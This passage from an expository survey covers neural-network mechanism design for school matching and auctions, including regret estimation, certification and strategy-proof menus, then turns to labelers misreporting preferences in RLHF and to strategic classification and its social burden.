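The trained networks were tested on 204,800 new markets. With $\lambda$ at zero, the network had almost no regret but was about as unstable as random serial dictatorship. With a high $\lambda$, it came close to deferred acceptance. Networks trained with intermediate values of $\lambda$ did substantially better than the existing compromise of running deferred acceptance with some probability and random serial dictatorship otherwise. When participants' preferences had little in common, a network could have much lower regret than deferred acceptance and be almost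 as stable. When preferences were similar, it could be much more stable than random serial dictatorship with very little regret.

Random serial dictatorship was a weak benchmark, however. Ravindranath and colleagues used it because they knew of no better rule that was strategy-proof for both sides. Sugano has since calculated some. His method treats the probability of each match in each possible market as an unknown, writes one inequality for every way a participant could gain by lying, and finds the least unstable rule that satisfies them all. With three students and three schools, the least unstable rule that leaves no acceptable place unused has an average instability of 0.235, compared with 0.648 for random serial dictatorship. His measure of instability differs from the one above. The rule is exactly strategy-proof, but the method works only for tiny markets. The full problem has 419,904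 unknowns with three participants on each side and would have about 1.8 trillion with four.

### Lies that the search misses

Most research on regret penalties concerns auctions, where the designer wants to maximize revenue. Nobody knows the best strategy-proof auction even for two bidders and two items. In 2019, Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet, a network that sets the allocation and payments, and trained it to raise revenue while keeping regret low.

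A bid can be any amount, so a program cannot try every lie. It starts from one or more random false bids and repeatedly changes each one in the direction that most increases the bidder's gain. It then uses the gain from the best lie it finds as its estimate of regret. The search can get stuck at a lie that no small change would improve, even though a very different lie would pay more. A search that misses the best lie underestimates regret, which makes the auction look safer than it is.

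*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang et al., 2026) compares the searches for profitable lies used with four well-known auction networks. RegretNet's search used 1,000 starting points and 2,000 steps from each, while the search for a later network, RegretFormer, used one starting point and 1,000 steps. The paper then retests the networks with a better search, which first varies the bid on one item at a time, trying about 1,000 values for each, and uses the best lies it finds as starting points.

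| Network | Bidders, items | Regret by the original search (thousandths) | Regret by the better search (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3, 10 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| ALGnet | 3, 10 | 1.56 | 4.73 |
| CITransNet | 3, 10 | 0.24 | 4.82 |
| RegretFormer | 3, 10 | 5.17 | 365.80 |
| RegretFormer, stricter regret limit | 2, 2 | 0.04 | 18.31 |

RegretNet's estimate held up, but RegretFormer's regret was 71 times the original estimate in the larger auction and more than 450 times in the smaller one. Each item was worth at most 1 to a bidder, so a gain of 0.37 from lying is large. RegretFormer had appeared to earn 6.18 in the larger auction, compared with 5.54 for RegretNet. The 6.18 figure was calculated for honest bids, but bidders who could gain so much by lying would have little reason to bid honestly.

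More computation helps a search find regret, but the search method also matters. With 300 starting points, the estimated regret for the same ALGnet network rose from 0.14 thousandths after 100 steps to 4.67 after 2,000. For RegretFormer, RegretNet's large search found a regret of 10.59 thousandths, while ALGnet's smaller search, which moves in finer steps, found 144.02.

In one case, You and colleagues proved that the original search had underestimated regret. For ALGnet with ten items, the best lie about a single item gained the bidder 2.17 thousandths on average, but the original search found a gain of only 1.56 thousandths, even though it could change the bids on all ten. The better search also gives only a lower limit on regret, because a more profitable lie may exist. In two-item auctions, where You and colleagues could try every combination of bids on a fine grid, its estimate was within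 about 0.01 thousandths of the true figure.

Stronger searches do not remove the problem entirely. An and Du point out that training can overfit to the kinds of lies the search tries. Regret is also an average over simulated participants, so it can be low even if lying brings large gains in rare cases, and it may be higher for a different population.

### What certification can check

Certification replaces the search for profitable lies with a calculation guaranteed to find the most profitable one. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) used networks whose units each output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They described each unit with linear equations and a yes-or-no variable, which turned the whole network into an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A solver then finds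 the bid that gains a bidder the most.

The usual search found only about 60 to 80 percent of the average regret that certification revealed. Average regret was still small, usually below 1 percent of the most a bidder could gain from the auction, but at a few points it reached about 0.1.

Each certificate covers one bidder with one set of true values, facing one set of bids from the others. Curry and colleagues checked 1,000 randomly chosen cases in each of their smaller auctions, and their certificates do not cover any other cases. Computing a certificate took seconds with two items but averaged 161 seconds with two bidders and three items.

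The network also had to be changed to make it easier to check. RegretNet's design guarantees that no honest bidder pays more than her winnings are worth to her. This guarantee made the integer programme much harder to solve, so some versions replaced it with a penalty. In those versions, about 5 percent of the outcomes charged an honest bidder too much, though by tiny amounts.

*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) uses an integer programme to search for any set of bids where a winner would lose by bidding more, which a strategy-proof auction must rule out. The method still works only for tiny networks. When it finds a violation, further training penalises that case. If violations remain after training, a correction raises the winner's offer enough to remove them, so the final auction is always strategy-proof.

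Researchers can examine the calculations inside larger networks. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) studies how a trained network represents the state of an auction and how changing that representation affects allocations, payments and incentives. The paper presents this analysis as a way to supplement formal guarantees, not replace them.

### A menu that a student cannot influence

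*MIRT* (2026), a paper on auctions for content feeds, notes that because regret can be hard to measure, researchers have designed networks that are strategy-proof by construction. Several of these designs pass the menu test by keeping each participant's report out of the network that generates her menu.

Sun and Yokoo (2026), in *MenuNet*, apply this idea to school choice. To make a student's menu, their network takes as input the other students' preferences, the schools' priorities and the numbers of seats. It does not receive her own preferences. Its output is a probability $p_c$ for each school $c$ that the school will be available to her. The rule then goes down her list and gives her the first available school, so her chance of getting the $j$-th school on her list is

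$$P(c_j) = p_{c_j} \prod_{k<j} (1 - p_{c_k}).$$

To see why lying cannot help, suppose she values school A at $a$ and school B at $b$, with $a > b$, and is deciding which of the two to put in the next position on her list. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that no school higher on the list is available. If she puts A before B, these two positions contribute $\alpha[p_A a + (1-p_A)p_B b]$ to her expected value. If she puts B before A, they contribute $\alpha[p_B b + (1-p_B)p_A a]$. The difference is

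$$\alpha\, p_A\, p_B\, (a - b),$$

which is never negative. If A is worth 10, B is worth 6, each is available half the time and both are at the top of her list, putting A first gives her 6.5 and putting B first gives her 5.5. A series of such swaps turns any false ranking into the true one, and no swap makes her worse off, so honesty is best.

This proof does not depend on the weights. A MenuNet with random weights would assign students badly, but no student could get a better result by lying.

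Because the network makes each menu separately, too many students may end up at the same school. Sun and Yokoo discourage this with a penalty for overcrowding. Ravindranath and colleagues make the opposite choice, with a network that always produces a feasible matching but only discourages lying.

The penalty also applies to the expected number of students at each school. If 200 students each have a 50 percent chance of a place at a school with 100 seats, the expected number is exactly 100, but with independent draws the school would have too many students nearly half the time. Sun and Yokoo study districts that allow some overcrowding but limit the total across all schools. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to implement the network's probabilities as a lottery over matchings that all respect this limit.

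Sun and Yokoo chose this setting because a stable matching may not exist when schools share a limit. Suppose two students each prefer the school where the other has higher priority, and the district can place only one of them. If it places student 1 at the school where she has priority, she would rather be at the other one, and moving her would take nobody's place. If it places her at the school she prefers, student 2 is left without a place despite having higher priority there. The same problem arises if it places student 2 instead. Since some student will have a complaint in such cases, Sun and Yokoo train the network to keep complaints small on average, protect the worst-off student and spread the burden evenly. The designer makes a value judgement in setting the weight on each aim.

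In simulations with 10 schools and between 100 and 2,000 students, MenuNet caused less justified envy than random serial dictatorship and wasted fewer places than deferred acceptance. Students were slightly less satisfied on average under MenuNet than under either rule. Training for 1,000 students took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to deferred acceptance, which had to divide the extra places equally among the schools before anyone submitted a list. Sun and Yokoo leave comparisons with more specialised strategy-proof rules to future work.

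### Learning only the order of choice

Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples*, restrict the network much more. Their system, NeuralSD, is for officials who can recognise a good matching but cannot write down what makes it good. The network learns from examples of such matchings. It takes only participants' public attributes as input and outputs only an order of participants, which serial dictatorship then uses to produce the matching. Reported preferences don't affect the order, so the rule is strategy-proof for both sides whatever the network has learned.

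Because the network controls only the order, it cannot imitate the examples closely. Maruo and colleagues trained NeuralSD on examples generated with deferred acceptance and tested it on markets with 200 participants on each side. Under NeuralSD, 9.0 percent of all possible pairs would rather have been matched with each other, compared with 9.4 percent under a random order. When the examples came from a rule that maximises total satisfaction, NeuralSD reached 91.5 percent of the maximum and a random order reached 89.5 percent. These small gains may not carry over to real markets, because the simulated participants preferred partners with attributes similar to their own, which made the attributes unusually informative.

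The guarantee also assumes that nobody can manipulate the attributes, as some American hospitals may have done by putting heart patients on balloon pumps.

### Correcting the menus after training

GemNet, an auction design by Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), leaves much more for the network to learn. It offers each bidder a menu of several hundred bundles, with contents and prices that depend only on the other bidders' bids, and then assigns her the bundle that is best for her according to her own bid. As in MenuNet, these choices can conflict, because two bidders' best bundles may contain the same item.

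If two bidders choose the same item, the auctioneer cannot simply take it away from one of them. Each bidder's bid helps to determine the other's menu, so the bidder who would lose the item could change her bid to make the other choose something else. Wang and colleagues instead penalise such clashes during training, then remove any that remain by changing prices. Suppose Ann's best choice is item X. Ben values X at 2 and Y at 6, and his menu offers both items for 5 or Y alone for 4. He would choose both, for a gain of 3. If the price of both rises to just over 6, he chooses Y alone, leaving X for Ann.

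The price changes in Ben's menu depend only on Ann's bids, so he can't trigger or avoid them by lying. But his bids affect Ann's menu and therefore her choice, so the new prices must prevent a clash for every bid he might make. Integer programmes find suitable prices for a grid of possible bids. To cover the bids in between, Wang and colleagues calculate how fast the network's output can change between grid points, and add a safety margin large enough that no change in a bidder's choice can cause a clash. A solution always exists, because in the worst case the prices can rise until a bidder prefers to buy nothing.

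GemNet's finished auction is exactly strategy-proof and never sells an item twice. With two bidders and two items, it earns 0.878 according to the paper's table of results, or 0.898 according to its text. Selling each item separately by the best single-item auction earns 0.833. Wang and colleagues compare GemNet with the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer, which earned 0.908, suggesting that the guarantee costs some revenue. But they warn that the real regret of those networks may be higher than estimated, and later tests by You and colleagues confirmed this for RegretFormer. RegretNet's low regret held up in this setting, and it earned 0.878 in the later tests, so the guarantee may cost little or no revenue here.

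The correction takes a lot of computation. Even this small auction needed 3,527 integer programmes. Each would have taken nearly three hours on average, but shortcuts that rely on the trained network already having few clashes reduced this to about a second. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. MenuNet cannot use the same correction because school places have no prices to raise.

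### Guarantees for learned AI objectives

A developer who penalises an AI system for each exploit that testers find relies on a search, as the training of RegretFormer did. The penalty makes those exploits and similar ones rarer, but the measured rate of exploits depends on how well the testers searched, and people who stand to gain from an exploit may search harder.

A developer who wants a guarantee instead must decide in advance which information must not affect which outcome. For example, if each user chooses from a list of answer styles, her own ratings must never change that list, so the system cannot learn from them that none of the styles suits her.

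GemNet's solution does not extend to one model that serves everyone. GemNet has to prevent bidders from choosing the same item, but labelers who share a model would all have to choose the same item from their separate menus. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to that choice however the developer designs the network.

Even where the restriction is possible, it prevents only one kind of manipulation. In MenuNet, each student's report affects the other students' menus, so two students who coordinate their lies might both gain. The proof also assumes that the network's weights are fixed. If a district retrained the network each year on the lists that families submitted, this year's lists would influence next year's menus, and a parent with a younger child might have a reason to lie. An AI developer who regularly retrains a model on its users' ratings would give those users the same opportunity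 to manipulate it.

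## People who misreport while training an AI model

RLHF is a mechanism that turns labelers' comparisons into one policy for everyone. A labeler gains from a false comparison if it makes the trained model behave more as she wants.

### How pooled comparisons become a vote

Developers usually pool the comparisons and fit one reward model to them, without identifying who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when labelers disagree, the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all possible opponents.

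This follows from the condition for the best fit. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of labelers who prefer $a$ to $b$, and $\hat u$ is the fitted score, then for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as before. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The result assumes plentiful data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

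A Borda count doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of value from this information and 20 percent gain 10, it is worth 1.2 units per user on average. But it loses 80 percent of its comparisons, so training removes it. No method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the average value.

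The Borda count also rewards lying. In the school-board vote, member 1 made site b win by ranking its strongest rival, c, last. A labeler can do the same for her favourite answer by marking its strongest rival as worse than answers she thinks are worse than that rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues inferred this incentive from the Borda count's known weakness and did not test it on labelers.

The lie works because the developer trains the model towards the highest-scoring answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a model that instead chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the scores imply. If 70 percent of labelers prefer an answer, the model gives it about 70 percent of the time. Each labeler then moves the model towards the answer she reports, so she has no reason to misreport. They prove that pooled RLHF is strategy-proof for this model if honest labelers always choose the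 answer they prefer and the model faces the same questions in use as in training. If honest labelers sometimes choose the other answer, as the usual statistical model assumes, a labeler with a slight preference gains by choosing her favourite every time. Real training usually favours high-scoring answers more strongly than this model does, so labelers should gain more from strategic lies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where labelers disagree. They tested this on data in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 percent of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13.4 percent. This method makes the model safer when labelers are honest,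 but it may give liars more power, since a few people who pretend to hate an answer could lower the bottom of its range.

### A profitable lie with two labelers

Instead of pooling labelers' views, a developer can estimate each labeler's preferences separately and choose the policy with the highest total value. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this method also rewards lying.

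In their example, each answer has two features, which could be detail and warmth. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0), and labeler 2 cares only about warmth, so her weights are (0, 1). An answer's value to a labeler is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for that feature.

| | Answer a | Answer b |
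|---|---|---|
| True value to labeler 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to labeler 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Value labeler 1 claims, with weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with her claim | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both labelers are honest, the developer chooses a. If labeler 1 answers the comparisons like someone who dislikes warmth, the developer chooses b. Labeler 1's payoff then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

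Protecting the worst-off labeler does not solve the problem. Suppose the developer maximises the lowest value any labeler gets, and labeler 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2), so she values a at 1/2 and b at 3/8. If the labelers report honestly, the developer chooses a. If labeler 1 again claims to dislike warmth, she appears to get nothing from a, and the developer switches to b to protect her.

One labeler who lies can destroy almost all of the value that labelers would get from the developer's choice. Suppose most labelers want accuracy, one wants humour, and nobody cares about emoji. One answer is accurate, and the other is slightly funny and full of emoji. If the labeler who wants humour claims to love emoji, the developer may choose the second answer, which is worth almost nothing to anyone. The lie works only if she can claim a preference strong enough to outweigh everyone else's combined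 preference for accuracy.

### The cost of ruling out every lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategy-proof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total value in the worst case.

The proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a possible answer to a single prompt, with a feature of its own. A labeler values her first choice at 1, her second at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A strategy-proof training method would then also be a strategy-proof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must have a dictator or be limited to two possible winners. Both do badly in some cases:

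- Suppose labeler 1 is the dictator. Her favourite is everyone else's last choice, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method picks her favourite, for a total of about 1, when her second choice would give almost $k$.
- Suppose only two answers can ever win. If all the labelers agree that two other answers are the best, the total is close to zero.

For methods that use chance, the proof uses a case where every labeler has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. A randomly drawn dictator never picks this compromise, so the total is again about 1 instead of almost $k$. However, the proof doesn't cover some strategy-proof lotteries. A developer could draw a labeler at random and then toss a coin between her top two answers, which would select the compromise half the time. This lottery also fails if the compromise is everyone's third choice but still worth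 almost 1 to each of them. The bound may therefore hold for all lotteries, but it needs a longer proof.

A worst-case bound is a poor guide to typical losses. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much is lost by drawing a labeler at random, using people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. The loss was limited in all four cases. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which option was better and differed in how strongly they preferred it. The method can still do very badly in cases like the Pell Grant example, where a minority cares intensely about something that the majority mildly dislikes.

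### The median method

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result by restricting the problem. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights she reported.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers. Repeat this for every combination of weights within the regions, which gives a set of possible medians.
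4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

As with the school start time, a labeler cannot pull a median towards her own view by exaggerating. But this makes the method strategy-proof only if the developer can set every feature independently. The best policy then raises features with a positive median weight, and lowers those with a negative one, as far as possible. In effect, labelers hold a separate majority vote on each feature, and a majority vote between two options is strategy-proof.

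Real answers rarely allow this. A chatbot that gives more detail becomes less brief, and one that always helps will sometimes help with something harmful. If the developer has to choose between the two answers in the earlier example, more detail comes at the expense of warmth, and the median method rewards lying:

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
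| Labeler 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Labeler 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 3 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| Median weights | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 |

When everyone reports honestly, the method chooses answer a. If labeler 1 claims a weight of 9 on detail, the median weight on detail rises to 9. Answer b then scores 6.75 and answer a scores 6, so the method chooses b, which she prefers. The true total falls from 12 to 11.25.

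Even when the features are independent, the method is only approximately strategy-proof, because an estimation error can turn a small positive weight into a negative one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ can gain at most

$$C \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons each labeler makes and $C$ is a constant. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if her comparisons reveal little about some policy the developer might choose. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve the bound.

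If labelers are honest, the average value per labeler falls short of the best possible by at most

$$C \sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C k \kappa^{*} \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^{*}$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. More labelers reduce the first term but increase the second. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

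The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of labelers grows. The proof assumes this, but it is false when opinions are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the average weight is 1.2 and the median is −1, however many labelers take part. Like a pooled reward model, the method would remove the information about grants.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that holding a separate vote on each question the model will face is also strategy-proof if a labeler's total satisfaction is the sum of her satisfaction with each decision. Instead of assuming independent features, this method assumes that the developer knows which questions users will ask.

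### Charging for influence and paying for honesty

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is about groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that share the cost of training one model. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The developer maximises the total reported value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

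Without payments, almost every group gains by lying. A group that sees some value in every answer but prefers some to others can do better by understating the value of its least favourite. Sun and colleagues therefore charge each group for the loss its participation causes the others, as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism does. Each group then does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. If the reward models the developer uses differ from the reported ones by at most $\varepsilon$, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its preferences.

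They tested this with Llama 2 7B, an open-weight language model, and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but the payments removed the gain.

To calculate these payments exactly, the developer has to train an extra model for each group, leaving that group out. The developer could instead use versions saved during the main training run, but a group's report affects those versions, so the guarantee no longer holds. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee but may leave the developer owing money to a group.

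*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) describes an auction that avoids extra training by selling influence over one reply at a time. A language model writes several candidate replies, and each advertiser states how much each reply is worth to them. The auction then draws a reply at random, favouring replies that advertisers value and that the original model would be likely to give. At the setting used in the experiments, one extra unit of total advertiser value makes a reply about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn.

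Soumalias and colleagues use a payment formula that makes honesty an advertiser's best strategy for any set of candidate replies. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments would not work here, because they guarantee honesty only if the auction finds the best possible outcome, and nobody can search all possible replies. In tests with 50 user questions, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the theoretical optimum. An advertiser can still end up worse off by taking part, because she may dislike the reply.

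It would be strange to give participants who can pay more a greater influence over what an AI model may say about abortion, though such a rule may suit advertisers. Developers also pay labelers, and few labelers would pay to do the work.

Other schemes pay people for answers that appear honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points to the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for questions with no answer key. It asks people for their own answer and a prediction of what others will say, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. This makes honesty an equilibrium, but the scheme is not strategy-proof. These payments work on people who care mainly about the money, but a labeler who wants to change the model's politics may be willing to give up a small bonus.

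*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method without payments that gives each group of like-minded labelers influence in proportion to its size. It assumes a group cares only about how often the model gives its favourite answer. A group then does best by naming its true favourite, and there is a limit to how much it can gain in equilibrium by misreporting the rest of its ranking.

### Whether labelers do this in practice

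Siththaranjan, Kleine Buening, Sun and their colleagues use proofs, constructed examples and simulations to show that people can benefit from misreporting. They do not document a real labeler or organised group that has done it.

A hired labeler probably has little to gain by misreporting to steer the model. She is one of many, she sees only some of the comparisons, and she may not know which answers are close rivals. She may have a stronger reason to give the answer she thinks the developer wants, even when she disagrees with it, since this can protect her job if the developer checks her work against expected answers.

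Users have more opportunity to misreport, because chatbots such as ChatGPT sometimes show them two answers and ask which is better. Users also choose their own questions, and an organised group could coordinate its ratings. The median method would not prevent such coordination.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, address a different problem, which is that users may click carelessly. They generate the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. If $p$ is the share of all people who would prefer the stronger model's answer, a user chooses it with probability

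$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big),$$

where $\eta$ is her attentiveness, from 0 to 1. Suppose that attentive people prefer the stronger model 70 percent of the time. A user who does so 70 percent of the time then appears fully attentive, and one who does so half the time appears to be guessing. The developer keeps only the ratings of users who seem attentive.

This filter would miss a user who rates honestly on most topics and lies about one. It could also discard an honest user with unusual tastes, because someone who often prefers the weaker model's answers looks the same as someone who is guessing.

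### Whether labelers have preferences to report

The definition of strategy-proofness compares a false report with a true one, so it requires each participant to have a true preference. A parent who has visited three schools probably has one, but a labeler with ten seconds to decide which of two answers about immigration is less biased may not.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not express preferences. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Some labelers may have no view but answer because the task requires it. Others may form a view on the spot, influenced by the wording of the question. Others may have firm views but interpret a word such as "helpful" differently.

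In tests on two existing datasets, removing the least consistent labelers reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of labelers would reverse some close majorities. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so adding more of them would not cancel out the error. They accept that labelers often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

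The repeated kidney survey by Boerstler and colleagues suggests that changed answers are not just slips. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated questions they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They took longer over contested cases, and their answers were less stable on decisions they found difficult. When Keswani and colleagues asked interviewees to explain their views, two changed their minds about whether a patient's dependants should matter.

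This instability makes lies harder to detect. If honest people reverse about one in eight of their judgements on contested questions, as they did in that survey, a labeler who reverses a few on purpose will not stand out.

A labeler's preference may also depend on what she believes the AI system can do. For example, she may prefer an ambitious software plan to a modest one if she thinks the system can finish it, and the modest one if she does not. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) recommends showing labelers how the system behaves before they judge it. This could make their answers more useful, but it also lets the developer influence those answers by choosing which behaviour to show.

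### Voters, witnesses or delegates

Whether a labeler's report is false also depends on what the developer asked her for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Labelers may extend the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may provide evidence about the facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, like voters or members of a small legislature.

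| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare them with the designers' own answers | As error |
| Witness to a fact | People with relevant knowledge | See whether labelers agree | As error, usually settled by majority |
| Witness to public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Do not expect agreement | As a result to record |
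| Voter | A random, representative sample | Do not expect agreement | As a conflict to settle fairly |

A delegate who finds a joke harmless should still mark it as offensive if it is offensive under company policy, but a voter who did the same would be misreporting.

Strategy-proofness matters most for voters, because only their own preferences count and nobody else can say that a vote is wrong. Designers can overrule a delegate and can sometimes check a witness's claim against other evidence. A developer who needs expert judgements about medical accuracy may therefore do better by checking credentials and testing answers than by adopting a median rule.

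Coyne argues that labelers can have real authority over a company even though it hires them and writes their instructions, because an organisation can give up some of its power, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. But the labelers must be representative, and the company must agree to be bound by their decisions.

Coyne recommends splitting the task so that labelers can have a different role for each quality they judge. A developer could ask experts whether an answer is true and a representative panel whether the model should be allowed to give it. The two groups would need different safeguards. Removing inconsistent labelers is reasonable when they are witnesses, because their evidence is unreliable. If they are voters, removing them takes away their say, and democracies don't require voters to be consistent.

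## Users who change their behaviour to suit a deployed system

A parent who submits a false ranking of schools changes only what she writes on a form. Users of a deployed AI system often have to change what they actually do, such as how many credit cards they hold or which videos they watch, and they can lose money, time or enjoyment as a result. The system then treats the change as evidence about them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success at school, but parents who know the rule can buy books and store them unread in the attic.

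### A threshold that applicants can pay to reach

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game with two moves. The designer publishes a rule $f$, where $f(x)$ is 1 if the rule accepts someone with features $x$ and 0 if it rejects her. An applicant with features $x$ then moves to the features $x'$ that maximise

$$f(x') - c(x, x'),$$

where $c(x, x')$ is the cost of the change and acceptance is worth 1 to her. The designer wants to classify as many people as possible correctly, judged by their original features.

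Suppose a lender gives applicants a score from 0 to 100, with equally many people at every score. Everyone with a true score of 60 or more would repay a loan, and nobody else would. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant. Raising a score by one point costs the applicant 0.05 and doesn't make them more likely to repay. Applicants will therefore pay for up to 20 extra points, the number at which the cost equals the value of the loan.

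| Threshold | True score needed to get a loan | Bad loans, as a share of applicants | Creditworthy applicants who must pay to get in | Average cost per creditworthy applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 10% | 25% | 0.06 |
| 80 | 60 | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 80 the lender makes no mistakes, because only people who would repay can reach it. But applicants still inflate their scores, though the ones who do so are now those who would repay, rather than those who would default, as at 60. An applicant with a true score of 70 who doesn't inflate it gets no loan. The rule is accurate but not strategy-proof, because the threshold is set on the assumption that everyone exaggerates, which penalises anyone who doesn't.

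The same approach works with many features if the difficulty of a change depends only on how hard the old and new features are to acquire, as with the books. The designer can then accept everyone whose features would be hard enough to acquire, and can find a nearly optimal cut-off from examples. Hardt and colleagues tested this on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimates of difficulty were inaccurate.

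For more complicated costs, they proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can always find even a local optimum, meaning a rule that no small change would improve.

Designers often keep a system's decision rule secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable, because the rule may leak or outsiders may work it out from the system's decisions. A school district with a strategy-proof school-choice rule can publish every detail of it without enabling gaming.

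### Who pays for a higher threshold

The last column of the table shows the social burden, which *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines as the average cost to qualified people of being accepted. The paper proves that any classifier more accurate than one that ignores gaming must impose a higher social burden.

They therefore recommend considering thresholds between the two extremes. A disaster-relief agency, for example, can tolerate few false claims, but the people most in need may find it hardest to change their features. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) builds this choice into training through a penalty that lets the designer trade accuracy against such social costs.

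The burden also falls unequally if some people pay more to change their features. Suppose half the loan applicants pay 0.10 per point, so they can afford only 10 extra points. With a threshold of 70, the lender judges this group correctly but also lends to low-cost applicants with true scores between 50 and 60. With a threshold of 80, the lender judges the low-cost group correctly but rejects high-cost applicants with true scores between 60 and 70. Every threshold from 70 to 80 produces the same total number of mistakes, so the lender cannot use accuracy to choose among them.

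All these mistakes favour the group that can manipulate the system more easily. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan, 2018) proved that this holds much more generally when the designer must treat both groups alike. Its main example is college admissions, where richer students can pay for courses that raise their test scores without preparing them any better for college.

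Subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave applicants in both groups worse off. Suppose the lender uses a threshold of 70, and a subsidy then halves the high-cost group's cost to 0.05 per point. The lender can now raise the threshold to 80 and judge everyone correctly. A subsidised applicant with a true score of 65 used to pay 0.50 for five points and now pays 0.75 for fifteen. In the other group, some applicants lose their loans and others pay more for them. Only the lender can gain, provided the subsidy costs it less than its mistakes did. Hu and colleagues found such cases in their model, and in many of them everyone would have preferred a world where nobody could manipulate their features.

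Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a higher threshold widened the gap between the two groups' burdens. The researchers had no data on what it costs to raise a score and assumed a fixed cost per point. The gap widened at every cost they tried, but its size depends on that assumption.

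### Gaming and real improvement

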